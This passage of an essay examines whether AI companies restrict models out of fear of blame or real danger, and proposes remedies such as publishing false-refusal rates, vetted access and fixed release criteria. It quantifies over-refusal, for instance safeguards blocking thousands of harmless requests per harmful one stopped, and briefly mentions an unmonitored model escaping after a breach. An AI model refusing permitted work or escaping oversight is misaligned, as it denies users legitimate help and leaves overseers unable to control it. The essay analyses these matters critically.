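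Decisions the public never hears about can make companies' motives look better than they are. Suppose companies withhold 100 products, half out of fear of blame and half because of real danger. If they announce 10 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second, the public hears about 5 decisions driven by fear of blame and 30 driven by danger. Danger would seem to explain 86 percent of the decisions when it explains 50 percent. The bias could run the other way, since reporters may be more likely to uncover a decision that caused an argument inside the company. They learned a great deal about adult mode because it caused such an argument.

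The reasons companies give may be rationalizations, even when the executives believe them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. That may well be true, but a company that preferred not to know would leave the same record, and it would have no private evidence to act on.

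Internal documents would help most in determining whether reputation or expected value explains a decision, especially drafts written before executives knew how the decision would look. A company concerned mainly with reputation would be easy to recognize if its documents discussed headlines at length and hardly mentioned users' losses. Even then, a document about bad press might only reflect its author's job.

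### Ways to make forgone benefits count

One simple practice is to report both how many harmless requests a system refuses and how many harmful ones it answers. In its announcement about Astra, OpenAI reported an improvement from 59 to 91.5 percent on attempted misuse. It also warned there that safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to hacking, but gave no rate for those interruptions.

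The missing number can matter a lot. Suppose that 100 of every million requests are harmful, and that the improvement in OpenAI's test carries over to all of them. The new safeguards would stop about 32 more of the harmful ones. If the share of harmless requests they block stayed the same, that would be a pure gain. If that share rose from 1 to 2 percent, they would also block about 10,000 more harmless requests, or roughly 300 for each additional harmful request stopped.

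Evidence that such reporting changes decisions is weak. Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology block after outside testers and scientists showed how much it stopped, but the company had already called the block too broad at launch and might have narrowed it anyway. In Leaver's model, regulators lose their bias towards caution when every mistake is publicized. But she did not study a regulator that began publishing its needless refusals, and no published study appears to have examined an AI company that did. A company could run its own experiment by giving only some of its release reviewers an estimate of what users would lose from a delay, then comparing the reviewers' recommendations.

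If publicity about false refusals damaged a company enough, the company might start to answer requests that it should refuse. This is a reason to publish figures for both kinds of error together.

#### Access for vetted users

Vetting lets a company give a restricted model, or looser safeguards, to people it trusts. Anthropic (2026) has published a plan from October 2024 to judge potential partners by how trustworthy they are and how beneficial their intended use is. The second criterion directly accounts for the benefit lost by refusing access, which is rare in these policies. OpenAI's framework also allows access based on trust, and with Astra the company refuses a broader range of risky requests from accounts it considers more likely to misuse the model.

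The earlier example of a strict classifier shows why vetting users can help. Across all users, the strict setting produced about 21,000 extra false refusals for each extra harmful request it stopped. If vetting made harmful requests ten times rarer, the ratio would rise to about 211,000 to one among vetted users, so a looser setting would make more sense for them. One exception would be a group so skilled that a single dishonest member could do far more damage than an ordinary user.

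Vetted access has the best evidence of changing what companies do, since Anthropic used it for Mythos Preview and OpenAI used it for Astra's advanced hacking functions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period when AI may give defenders an advantage. Defenders who get access after the window closes can't fully make up for what they missed. But nobody can observe what the companies would have done without vetting. They might have withheld the models from everyone, or released them to everyone with stricter safeguards.

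Vetting also exposes a company to a new kind of blame: if an approved partner misuses a model, journalists will ask why the company approved that partner. A company that fears this may approve only large, well-known organizations. It would then exclude a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program, even though the volunteer could be just as useful a defender.

#### Criteria fixed before an incident

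A company that decides in advance what would make it hold back and what would make it release a model has less opportunity to react to headlines. The best example is Astra, whose development OpenAI slowed as the framework required, according to Axios. This suggests that the rule had some effect, but the Hugging Face break-in a month earlier had given OpenAI other reasons to be careful.

OpenAI still interpreted the rule for itself. The framework called for a halt to further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that level, it slowed some work and continued other work under stricter controls. It announced a rewrite of the framework eleven days after its first warning about Astra. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* suggests that the next step may be to make structured, evidence-based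 arguments, again about the risk of harm, before major training runs continue.

Anthropic's record also shows how easily a company can change its own criteria. In its first year under the policy, Anthropic completed one set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Its explanation, that the extra time produced better tests, was sensible. Replacing its commitment to pause was a much larger change, and it came when competition had made that commitment harder to keep.

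Outsiders with access to a company's internal work could see when it bends a rule and which products it quietly withholds. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. Their main task is to look for danger, so they would make forgone benefits count only if the company also asked them to report restrictions that no longer prevented much harm.
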